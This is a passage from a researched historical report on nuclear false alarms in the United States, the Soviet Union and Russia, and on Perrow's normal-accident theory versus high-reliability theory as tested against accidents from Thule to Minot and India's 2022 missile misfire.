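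NORAD's own rules similarly gave weight to the political situation. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD in effect treated satellites, radar and strategic intelligence as three equal sources, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. A crisis could therefore replace the second sensor. Because NORAD feared sabotage, it was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under those rules, alarming intelligence and a broken radar could together have produced a high-confidence report when no sensor had detected a missile.

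## The record of false alarms in the United States and Russia

Around 1980, officers in the American command posts discussed possible missile launches several times a day, and very few of those discussions involved any fear of war. Hart and Goldwater counted the calls over eighteen months:

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
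|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |
| Total | 3,703 | 147 | 4 |

Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 *Harvard Crimson* article, put the last two totals at 148 and five. The 148 looks like an addition error. Phillips counts a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980 as the fifth, but according to a White House staff memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm stayed below that level. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD timeline, also lists only a display conference.

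Real events usually prompted the 3,703 display conferences, so the total is not a count of narrow escapes. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the conferences as a routine response to foreign missile launches, and natural sources of heat also set them off. Officers held others when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor, in case it gave odd readings.

The counts are much less reliable for computer faults. NORAD could only estimate that its computers and communications sent out false data two or three times a year, because nobody kept records of such incidents before June 1980. The most alarming cases of 1979 and 1980 were of this kind.

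The rate also changed quickly. Routine calls rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, and calls about a possible threat rose from three to more than five every two weeks. Researchers later estimated the risk of war from yearly totals of the threat calls, which ranged from 43 to 255 between 1977 and 1983. The danger of a Soviet attack probably did not vary sixfold over those years. Changes in the sensors, in the number of Soviet launches and in officers' readiness to call seem more likely explanations.

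Threat assessment conferences are a better guide to the serious alarms. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wrote in October 1979 that the White House received alerts at this level two or three times a year, which fits the four that Hart and Goldwater found. Other conferences took place before their count begins, including one on 21 June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system called PARCS (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). That radar would have been among the last sensors to detect an incoming missile, so a report from it alone was doubtful from the start.

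### Objects that sensors took for missiles

In October 1960 an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, officers quickly understood that it was false.

Debris from old rockets caused false alarms for longer, because a piece falling out of orbit resembles an incoming warhead. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a missile launched from a submarine. It was tracking a rocket body that was about to re-enter the atmosphere. This was the alarm that left Odom wondering how to use his last four or five minutes. In a memo to Brzezinski the same day, he described how the duty officers handled it.

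The radar, one of three on the West Coast, indicated with high confidence that the missile would land 150 nautical miles offshore. According to Odom (1979) in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have opened a more urgent call, known as NUCFLASH, that would have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

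That was the right decision, but the officer departed from procedure to reach it. Odom was uneasy about the episode. He wrote that he could have reached Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision. He added that a few weeks earlier PARCS had reported another track with high confidence, which also turned out to be a falling space object. Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference for that track.

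The March 1980 alarm began with real launches from the Kuril Islands during a Soviet exercise. The projected track of one missile included part of North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles, while Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, counted two. Their dates differ only because 9.32 p.m. on 14 March in Washington was 15 March by Greenwich time.

Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference, and the president's emergency airborne command post began to roll as the conference started. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference, but after listening to the call he judged that convening it had been prudent.

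### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the warning screens at Cheyenne Mountain showed a Soviet attack of about 1,400 missiles. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the airborne command post took off without the president or the defence secretary on board.

The missiles were part of a simulation. According to the U.S. Space Force, Cheyenne Mountain had scheduled a test of new warning software that day, with a simulated world war running on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack crossed into the live display, and nobody ever established how. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that four months of investigation had failed to replicate the fault. His letter, published by the National Security Archive, leaves open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Early press reports said instead that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape,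 and many later accounts repeat this.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the fullest official account, a memo to President Carter from Defence Secretary Harold Brown. Brown wrote that the attack did not look obviously false to the staff at Cheyenne Mountain when it appeared on their display. Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had found nothing either, although the display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. A threat assessment conference ruled the warning false in under six minutes.

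Later accounts conflict with Brown's on how far the American forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Phillips wrote that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman silos were alerted. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to play the incident down, but he was writing to the president within two weeks of the event, about orders that would have been easy to check. Perhaps commanders told the missile crews about the warning without formally raising their alert level, which would explain most of the difference.

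The other conflict is over what NORAD concluded. According to a headline from a later document release by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed the missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but says NORAD was by then confident that *no* strategic attack was under way. The second version is much more likely, and the headline may have lost a "no". If NORAD's commander had judged the attack real, the next step would have been a missile attack conference with the president, and there is no record of one. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart that December that they had seen a very high probability of a false alarm almost from the start. The six-minute and eight-minute figures are compatible if the Pentagon's conference reached its view before NORAD completed its formal assessment.

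Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody would be able to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the live system twice more within four months.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two false events that occurred during tests. On 5 March 1980 engineers were testing a new radar on the West Coast that was not yet in service, and its computer classed a simulated target as a real one. The next day NORAD ran a larger test. A general supervised it, every user had 72 hours' notice, and special lights showed that a test was in progress. Somebody at the satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia, while the Pentagon's research chief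 blamed a wrong instruction from Colorado.

Brown's precautions helped, since those involved recognised the errors at once and no forces moved. But they only made a repeat easier to spot, which was less than he had promised the president. Keeping test computers off the live system was a better remedy. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alarms, the Pentagon approved a separate test centre in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the centre began work in September 1980.

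Soviet officers made the same mistake. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a warning radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration for a visiting senior party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a Soviet computer processed the recorded track of an American missile, kept for calibration, as if it were real. Podvig, who collected both cases, notes that neither set off the procedure for a retaliatory launch. He had almost no documents, but he is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known.

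A more recent case involved the public rather than the nuclear forces. On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill with a recorded message that included the words "this is not a drill". One employee took it for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the state telling people to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The military knew within minutes that no missile was coming, because its sensors showed none, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

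### Brezhnev's complaint and the night call to Brzezinski

Soviet leaders probably learned of the November alarm from American newspapers. On 14 November Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a private message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or his defence secretary about the warning while it lasted.

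Carter's officials argued for three weeks about how to answer Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, timed to influence NATO's coming decision on new missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no need for a sharp reply. He thought Moscow had reason to worry, wrote that false alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them. Odom's side won, and the reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow answered that it had been expressing a natural concern and had not wanted a polemic.

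Both men may have been right, since a government can exploit an incident and also be frightened by it. Brezhnev was correct on the main point of fact, since Carter had not been told during the alarm. Hart later asked NORAD the same question, and its officers replied that they had thought the warning false almost from the beginning.

The best-known story about these alarms gives a very different impression of how far up the chain of command they went. Robert Gates, then a White House staff member and later director of the CIA, published it in 1996 as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called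 a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Sources disagree on the date of the call. The National Security Archive's 2012 account and the Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) give 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), a nearly identical article, gives 3 June 1980. Some evidence favours June, because that alarm began at 2.26 in the morning and came from a fault that put 2s where there should have been zeros. Such a fault would produce a report of 2,200 missiles, but not one of 250.

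Odom's notes give some reason to doubt the June date. According to the National Security Archive's later release, he wrote of the Pentagon's conference on 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". If the note was for Brzezinski, as his notes on these calls usually were, it would be a strange thing to write to someone he had woken three times during the same alarm. The November date is also difficult, because three calls and a decision to wait would have to fit into an alarm that lasted six or eight minutes.

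Brzezinski may have merged several alarms in memory, or Gates may have done so in retelling the story. Odom certainly had a frightening call at four in the morning in October 1979. A national security adviser may plausibly have come close to waking the president once, but the story is too uncertain to show how close Carter came to deciding on a launch.

### A chip that would not fail again

The 1980 alarms came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A 46-cent computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a message that should have reported 000 missiles might report 002 or 200.

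A small version of the fault appeared on 28 May, but the incident was not public until the National Security Archive published Brown's memos in 2012. On 3 June the display in Nebraska showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles too. NORAD's own screens showed nothing, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

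Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater reported three reasons: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standard procedures, such a conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. Meanwhile, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for an emergency launch before the watch officer told it to stay put, according to a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, since published by the National Security Archive.

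On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the error, and bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the error to the chip, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

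The chip was probably still responsible, since the error had recurred in the same configuration. But the design of the test message mattered more than the failure of a 46-cent part, because parts wear out in every computer. If the line check had sent only a status code, a broken chip could have garbled it without producing a false report of missiles. NORAD made that change afterwards and added a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, duty officers in Nebraska now had to check NORAD's messages against direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, judged in 1981 that the changes should prevent a repeat of either the November or the June alarms.

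In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction in the Soviet Union automatically ordered the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centres, only one, at division level, obeyed. The others recognised a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. It was not a launch order, and Podvig doesn't count the incident as a true accident. The outcome is still uncomfortable because it depended on nearly every centre disobeying, and Soviet planners would have wanted all of them to obey a genuine alert.

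### Petrov and the satellites

The most famous false alarm came from a Soviet satellite system that had been in formal service for less than a year. On the night of 26 September 1983, its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more, enough for a "missile attack" warning. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow, reported that the alarm was false. Popular accounts say his judgement alone prevented a nuclear war.

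Petrov's reasoning shows how one officer came to dismiss an alarm. His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. They could also view the satellite picture directly, and it did not confirm any launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he doubted that the Americans would start one with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the new system was unreliable. A commission reporting to the defence minister later found that the software had misread the signal under difficult lighting conditions.

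Podvig accepts these facts but thinks the danger was smaller than the legend suggests. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff in Moscow, where such alarms arrived with some regularity, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. There is no evidence that officers there were ready to treat it as a real attack or were considering any action. Podvig believes they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Even if they had believed it, the procedure would have allowed the leaders only to send the preliminary command and wait for nuclear explosions, which would not have come.

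The argument about procedure is strong, and it rules out the simple version in which Petrov alone prevented a launch after a faulty satellite warning. The argument from the lack of evidence is weaker. Podvig himself calls the Soviet record fragmentary, and General Staff officers who half believed the alarm would have had little reason to say so in their memoirs. He also concedes that the leadership treated this alarm as more serious than others. Sending the preliminary command would also have been risky, since it would have made a launch possible while the leaders believed they were under attack.

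Petrov probably deserves credit for shortening a dangerous episode. Whether he prevented a war depends on how frightened leaders would have responded to a confirmed alarm, which is unknown.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole, reaching a height of about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time, to confer with his military leaders. Popular accounts describe this as the closest any leader has come to ordering a nuclear launch because of a false alarm.

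Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice most likely never reached the radar operators, or perhaps the warning command centre above them. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from that site, so the operators had no familiar track to compare it with. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's suitcase played any part. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that on the day after the launch officials showed Yeltsin how his terminal worked. The early reports were unreliable in other ways. The Interfax news agency said that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, but Russia had no missile defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

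Even if the leaders conferred, the procedure, as in 1983, allowed them to send only the preliminary command, and there is no account of them sending it. A president in political difficulty also stood to gain from appearing calm and in control of nuclear weapons. The doubts about the suitcase seem well founded, though much of the evidence comes from private correspondence and interviews.

If Podvig is right, no well-documented false alarm, American or Russian, reached a head of state while it was still unresolved. The many false alarms on record would then show how duty officers respond, but not how a president would.

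### Brown's case for human safeguards

After June 1980 Brown stopped promising that errors would not recur and warned Carter that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alarm. He now based his reassurance on what he called "human safeguards", the trained people who read the data at each stage. Because of them, he wrote, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They thought the United States had come nowhere near starting a war in June, and that readying the bombers had been a sensible precaution that committed nobody to an attack.

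The record supports much of this. In every case above, people identified the error before anyone took an irreversible step, usually within ten minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures, which suggests that the new checks worked.

"No chance" is a much stronger claim, and Brown may not have fully believed it. After the three incidents of May and June, he also told Carter that the situation was "very serious". In November and June, his officers could easily tell that the screens were wrong because working satellites and radars showed nothing. The October 1979 alarm and Petrov's were harder to dismiss because the sensor system itself was reporting missiles. In each of those cases, the outcome depended on one officer's willingness to disbelieve the system.

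The officers also faced no superpower crisis that would have made an attack seem likely. Scott Sagan argued that the outcomes could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension between the two governments. Soviet missile tests caused a separate alarm in March 1980, so such a coincidence was plausible.

Brown's safeguards covered only the American side. In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might mistake American bombers' precautionary preparations for take-off for an attack and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

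In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command could not be left to review the problems alone. His motives were partly political, as he hoped that appointing James Schlesinger to lead it would keep a critic quiet over the summer. But he also wanted forces and communications that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could respond when he chose instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could offer. Odom wanted to depend less than Brown did on people judging correctly in those minutes.

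Some of the safety came from operators' distrust of the machines. Podvig thinks the low reliability of the Soviet warning system made its operators quick to suspect a fault, as Petrov did. More reliable sensors would reduce that suspicion. In the earlier calculation, with a 1 in 100 chance of attack on a day of crisis and a false alarm on 0.5% of days, an alarm had about a two in three chance of being real. If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance would rise above 99%. An officer who saw a false alarm in a crisis would then have very little reason to doubt it.

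## How organisations produce nuclear accidents

Harold Brown's "human safeguards" were people in large military organisations, so they were only as dependable as those organisations. Since the 1980s sociologists have argued about how dependable an organisation in charge of a dangerous technology can be. Charles Perrow held that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent one. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to organisations that did dangerous work every day and seemed to have avoided disaster for decades.

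### Perrow's two variables

Perrow built his theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where over half the reactor core melted. In *Normal Accidents*, he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

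Perrow's first variable, *interactive complexity*, is how far failures in different parts of a system can combine in ways nobody planned for. An assembly line has little of it, because a fault in the middle does not interact with one near the end. A chemical plant has more, because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in one place can show up somewhere else. The second variable, *coupling*, is how hard it is to stop or correct a failure once it starts. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, since anyone can see why it failed but nobody can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term.

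Normal accidents happen only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's chart of technologies puts nuclear weapons and military early warning in the same corner as nuclear power plants. The NORAD chip failure of June 1980 had both properties, because a routine line check used the same format as an attack warning and officers had only minutes to tell them apart. Perrow expected normal accidents to be rare.

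Adding safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail, because each one adds parts and connections. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a reactor in Michigan where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Several safeguards can also share a hidden weakness, so that one event disables them all, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. For example, a hospital that keeps both emergency generators in the same basement can lose both in a flood.

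Perrow saw no good way to distribute authority either. When a failure spreads fast, someone at the top who can see the whole system has to act at once, but when small failures combine unexpectedly, only the people on the spot can work out what is happening. Nuclear forces need both kinds of authority. Only the president could order American missiles to launch, but duty officers worked out in 1979 and 1980 that the warnings on their screens were false.

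### The high-reliability answer

Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began research on high-reliability organisations at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied organisations including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They did not think the people in these organisations were unusually rational. Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *High reliability organizations* (2019), says they made the more plausible assumption that good design and management can make up for familiar human weaknesses.

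The Berkeley group and its allies recommended four remedies:

- *Leaders who put safety first.* Senior people give safety at least as much weight as performance, and everyone below them agrees. A carrier captain cancels flying in bad weather and nobody complains about the schedule.
- *Redundancy.* Several people or devices check the same thing, so that one catches what another misses.
- *A strong safety culture.* Training gives everyone the same habits, so that superiors can trust the person nearest the problem to act without waiting for orders.
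- *Learning by trial and error.* The organisation studies its accidents and near misses and changes its procedures.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that these examples refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can delay or divert a landing. Perrow would expect such loosely coupled systems to be fairly safe. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or replace a dangerous material. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

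High-reliability theory predicts that nuclear forces will make few dangerous errors, that backups will catch them, and that an organisation will not repeat an error it has studied. Perrow's theory predicts that small errors will keep combining in unforeseen ways, above all during alerts, and that some safeguards will themselves cause problems. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show which theory is right, because Perrow also expected the worst accidents to be rare.

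### How Sagan tested the theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined what had gone wrong inside the American nuclear forces, using formerly classified archives, documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and eyewitness accounts. Robertson's review, also titled *The Limits of Safety*, lists his cases as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the later NORAD warning system and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan then used the American nuclear alert of October 1973 to check whether the military had learned from its earlier mistakes.

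American nuclear commands were a hard test for Perrow's theory because high-reliability remedies should have worked there if they work anywhere. The commands had ample money, multiple backups, strict discipline and leaders who knew they might die in an accident themselves.

Sagan found a long series of near accidents, many of them previously unknown. He concluded that redundancy, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe. *Limits of safety*, a short summary of the research, gives three reasons. Extra safety devices produced hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling let a failure in one system spread to others, and people protected their own part of the organisation, which made it harder to learn from mistakes. Perrow regarded the last point as an addition to his own theory, in which group interests had a smaller role.

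Sagan did not think the officers were incompetent. He wrote that they had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", though with less than outsiders believed (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

Sagan's evidence shows that the high-reliability remedies did not eliminate dangerous errors, but it doesn't show how much they reduced them. Archives record the errors that happened but seldom those that a good procedure prevented. Nobody has a reliable total of routine operations either, and twenty dangerous incidents would be alarming in a thousand operations but impressive in a million.

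### Volk Field, Vandenberg and Thule

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. American forces went to DEFCON 3, a higher state of alert, and Strategic Air Command raised its airborne alert from 12 bomber flights a day to 66, according to *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019).

Around midnight on 25 October a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur. He shot at it and set off an alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the klaxon for launching nuclear-armed interceptors. The pilots expected no drills at that level of alert, so they had good reason to think war had begun. Their aircraft were starting down the runway when an officer who had learned of the mistake drove towards them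 flashing his lights.

The interceptors carried rockets for shooting down bombers over North America, so their take-off would not have been an attack on the Soviet Union. It was more likely that the pilots, believing they were at war, would mistake one of the many American bombers in the air for an enemy. Still, the episode fits Perrow's theory closely. A bear and a wiring fault are each harmless alone, nobody would have thought to plan for both together, and the pilots were minutes from take-off. The link between the bases, meant to make them safer, spread the error from one to another. One officer stopped the aircraft by improvising after the designed safeguards had failed.

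The next day's incident happened at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which tested long-range missiles by firing them towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, writes that Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles there and aimed them at the Soviet Union and its allies. At four in the morning on 26 October, officers launched the tenth in a test scheduled before the crisis, without consulting Washington. Nobody had considered how a launch from a base preparing for war might look to a Soviet observer.

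Toton and Scouras call this a high-risk close call, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union noticed the launch, and no satellite was watching. Any warning would have had to come from a source such as an agent or a ship near the base and reach Moscow within about half an hour to matter. They also write that the nine missiles were ready *by* 30 October, so the arming may have been incomplete when the tenth took off. The coupling was not tight either, because officers had four days to cancel the test after the alert began. The better explanation is a division of labour between the people running the tests, who were not thinking about the crisis, and the people managing the crisis, who did not know about the test.

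The bomber patrol near Thule, Greenland, is the clearest example of a safeguard that could have caused the error it was meant to prevent. The air base at Thule housed a missile-warning radar. If commanders in the United States lost contact with the radar, they would need to know whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications line had broken. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circling nearby, so that its crew could look down and report.

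On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had stowed near a heating vent on a bomber caught fire. The crew bailed out above the base, and one of the seven men died. The empty aircraft turned and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

If the aircraft had crashed into the radar station instead, commanders would have lost both the radar and the aircraft that was supposed to tell them why it had gone silent. They also had sensors that reported nuclear flashes near important sites, but the crash could have cut those lines too. If a bomb had exploded with a nuclear yield, the sensors might have reported it correctly, and the report would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The backups were not independent, because a single crash could have affected them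 all. Sagan discusses the crash in a chapter called "Redundancy and Reliability".

War would still have been unlikely that day, because the radars in Alaska and England would have shown no missiles and the superpowers were not in a crisis. But the low risk was partly a matter of timing. Two days later North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and Washington sent aircraft and warships to the region.

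Accidents on the ground can also be mistaken for an attack. In 1988 a huge ammunition dump at Ojheri, near the Pakistani city of Rawalpindi, blew up, and according to Sagan some decision-makers feared that an Indian attack had begun. A fire during the loading of rockets appears to have caused the explosion, although some people suspected sabotage. If a warhead exploded by accident at a base in India or Pakistan, leaders would have only minutes to decide whether it was an attack, with far more at stake.

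### Soviet custody of warheads

A Soviet bomber could not easily have had an accident like the one at Thule. Podvig writes that, by all indications, Soviet bombers took off with nuclear weapons only for nuclear tests. He knows of only one case in which a bomber landed with a weapon on board, after the crew had to abandon a test.

A separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, kept the warheads in its own storage sites. In a crisis its staff would have taken them out and fitted them to missiles or aircraft. Soviet planners considered this delay acceptable because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long period of tension or conventional fighting.

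Exceptions included naval crews, who took custody of their weapons when they went to sea, and missiles in silos, which had their warheads on from the second half of the 1960s. Most of the known Soviet accidents involved these exceptions. Two missiles exploded in their silos in 1967. In September 1977 a human error during loading damaged a missile's fuel tanks at a submarine base in Kamchatka, and the explosion threw the warhead, undamaged, into the water. The Soviet Union also lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea, with 25 nuclear weapons aboard.

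By contrast, Podvig found no known accident involving the shorter-range weapons that stayed in storage, even though the military moved thousands of them by rail as the Soviet Union collapsed. Some incidents may never have become public, but the pattern is what Perrow would predict, because keeping warheads apart from missiles and aircraft loosens the coupling. A fire in an unarmed bomber, for example, does not involve a nuclear weapon.

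The Soviet designers also set a numerical target under which an unauthorised launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Such a target is useful for designing locks and codes, but it covers only the failures the designers have thought of.

### Errors since the Cold War

By 2007 American bombers were no longer on nuclear alert, and modern navigation and better-designed warheads had removed some of the older dangers. The errors that followed came mainly from routine work.

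On 29 August 2007 a ground crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale in Louisiana, where the Air Force was sending them for retirement. All of them should have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing still had nuclear ones. The handlers in the storage area were supposed to check the warheads but did not, and the airman who inspected the load before take-off looked only at the missiles under the other wing. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew across the country the next day and then sat at Barksdale for hours. It took about 36 hours for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing.

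Nobody came close to using the weapons, and their design made an accidental nuclear explosion extremely unlikely even in a crash. But the Air Force failed at the most basic form of control, knowing where its warheads were. The incident also shows a limit to having several people make the same check. A second inspector helps only if he really inspects, and he has less reason to do so when he assumes that the first one did. Toton and Scouras attribute the flight to complacency. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads in 2008, after a further inquiry into the military's mistaken shipment of nuclear missile fuses to Taiwan.

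In the next scandal, in January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators discovered this during a drug inquiry and eventually suspected about half of the base's launch officers. The pass mark was 90%, and most of the officers probably knew enough to pass honestly, but they believed that their careers depended on scoring 100%. The insistence on perfection had taught them to hide small mistakes, which is close to the opposite of the safety culture that the Berkeley researchers had in mind.

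The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its *Personnel Reliability Program*, which combines psychological tests and safety training with monitoring for drug use and mental illness. Sagan reports that each year it removed between 2.5% and 5% of those it had previously certified. Two officers have to act together to launch. If 5% of officers were unsuitable and were distributed randomly among crews, both members would be unsuitable in about one crew in 400. At Malmstrom, however, the lapses were not random, because officers passed test answers to one another. A two-person rule protects much less when both people share the same bad habits. Cheating on a test is still very different from firing a missile, which also requires codes that crews do not hold.

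On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no explosive warhead, flew about 124 kilometres past the border in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed no one. Pakistan had tracked it and announced the intrusion the next day. India did not admit the launch until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

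The Indian inquiry reached a different conclusion in August. It found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. Pakistan called the findings inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation. It had also complained that India gave no immediate warning, although the two countries had hotlines for this.

The inquiry's published finding does not explain why a lapse during maintenance could launch a missile. Sagan had described a similar accident from 21 years earlier. In January 2001 India's defence secretary was inspecting a factory in Hyderabad that made Milan anti-tank missiles, which had been failing in tests. Staff had left the circuits of a display missile connected, and when the plant manager accidentally touched the start button, the missile flew through the quality control officer's body and killed him.

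Pakistan's restraint mattered most in 2022. Its officers saw a single missile, outside a crisis, and it did not hit a military target. During a confrontation, they would have had less than four minutes to decide what it meant, and they might have drawn a different conclusion. Sagan argued in 2001 that India and Pakistan had smaller and simpler arsenals than the superpowers but were more tightly coupled because they are neighbours.

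### Why organisations learn badly

On 28 October 1962, two days after the Vandenberg launch, an emergency radar facing Cuba showed a missile about to hit the Tampa area in Florida. A technician had put a training tape into the live system. Simulated data appeared on NORAD's live screens again in November 1979 and twice in March 1980. If organisations learned from trial and error as the high-reliability theorists hoped, a false alarm in the middle of the Cuban crisis should have been enough to prevent the later ones.

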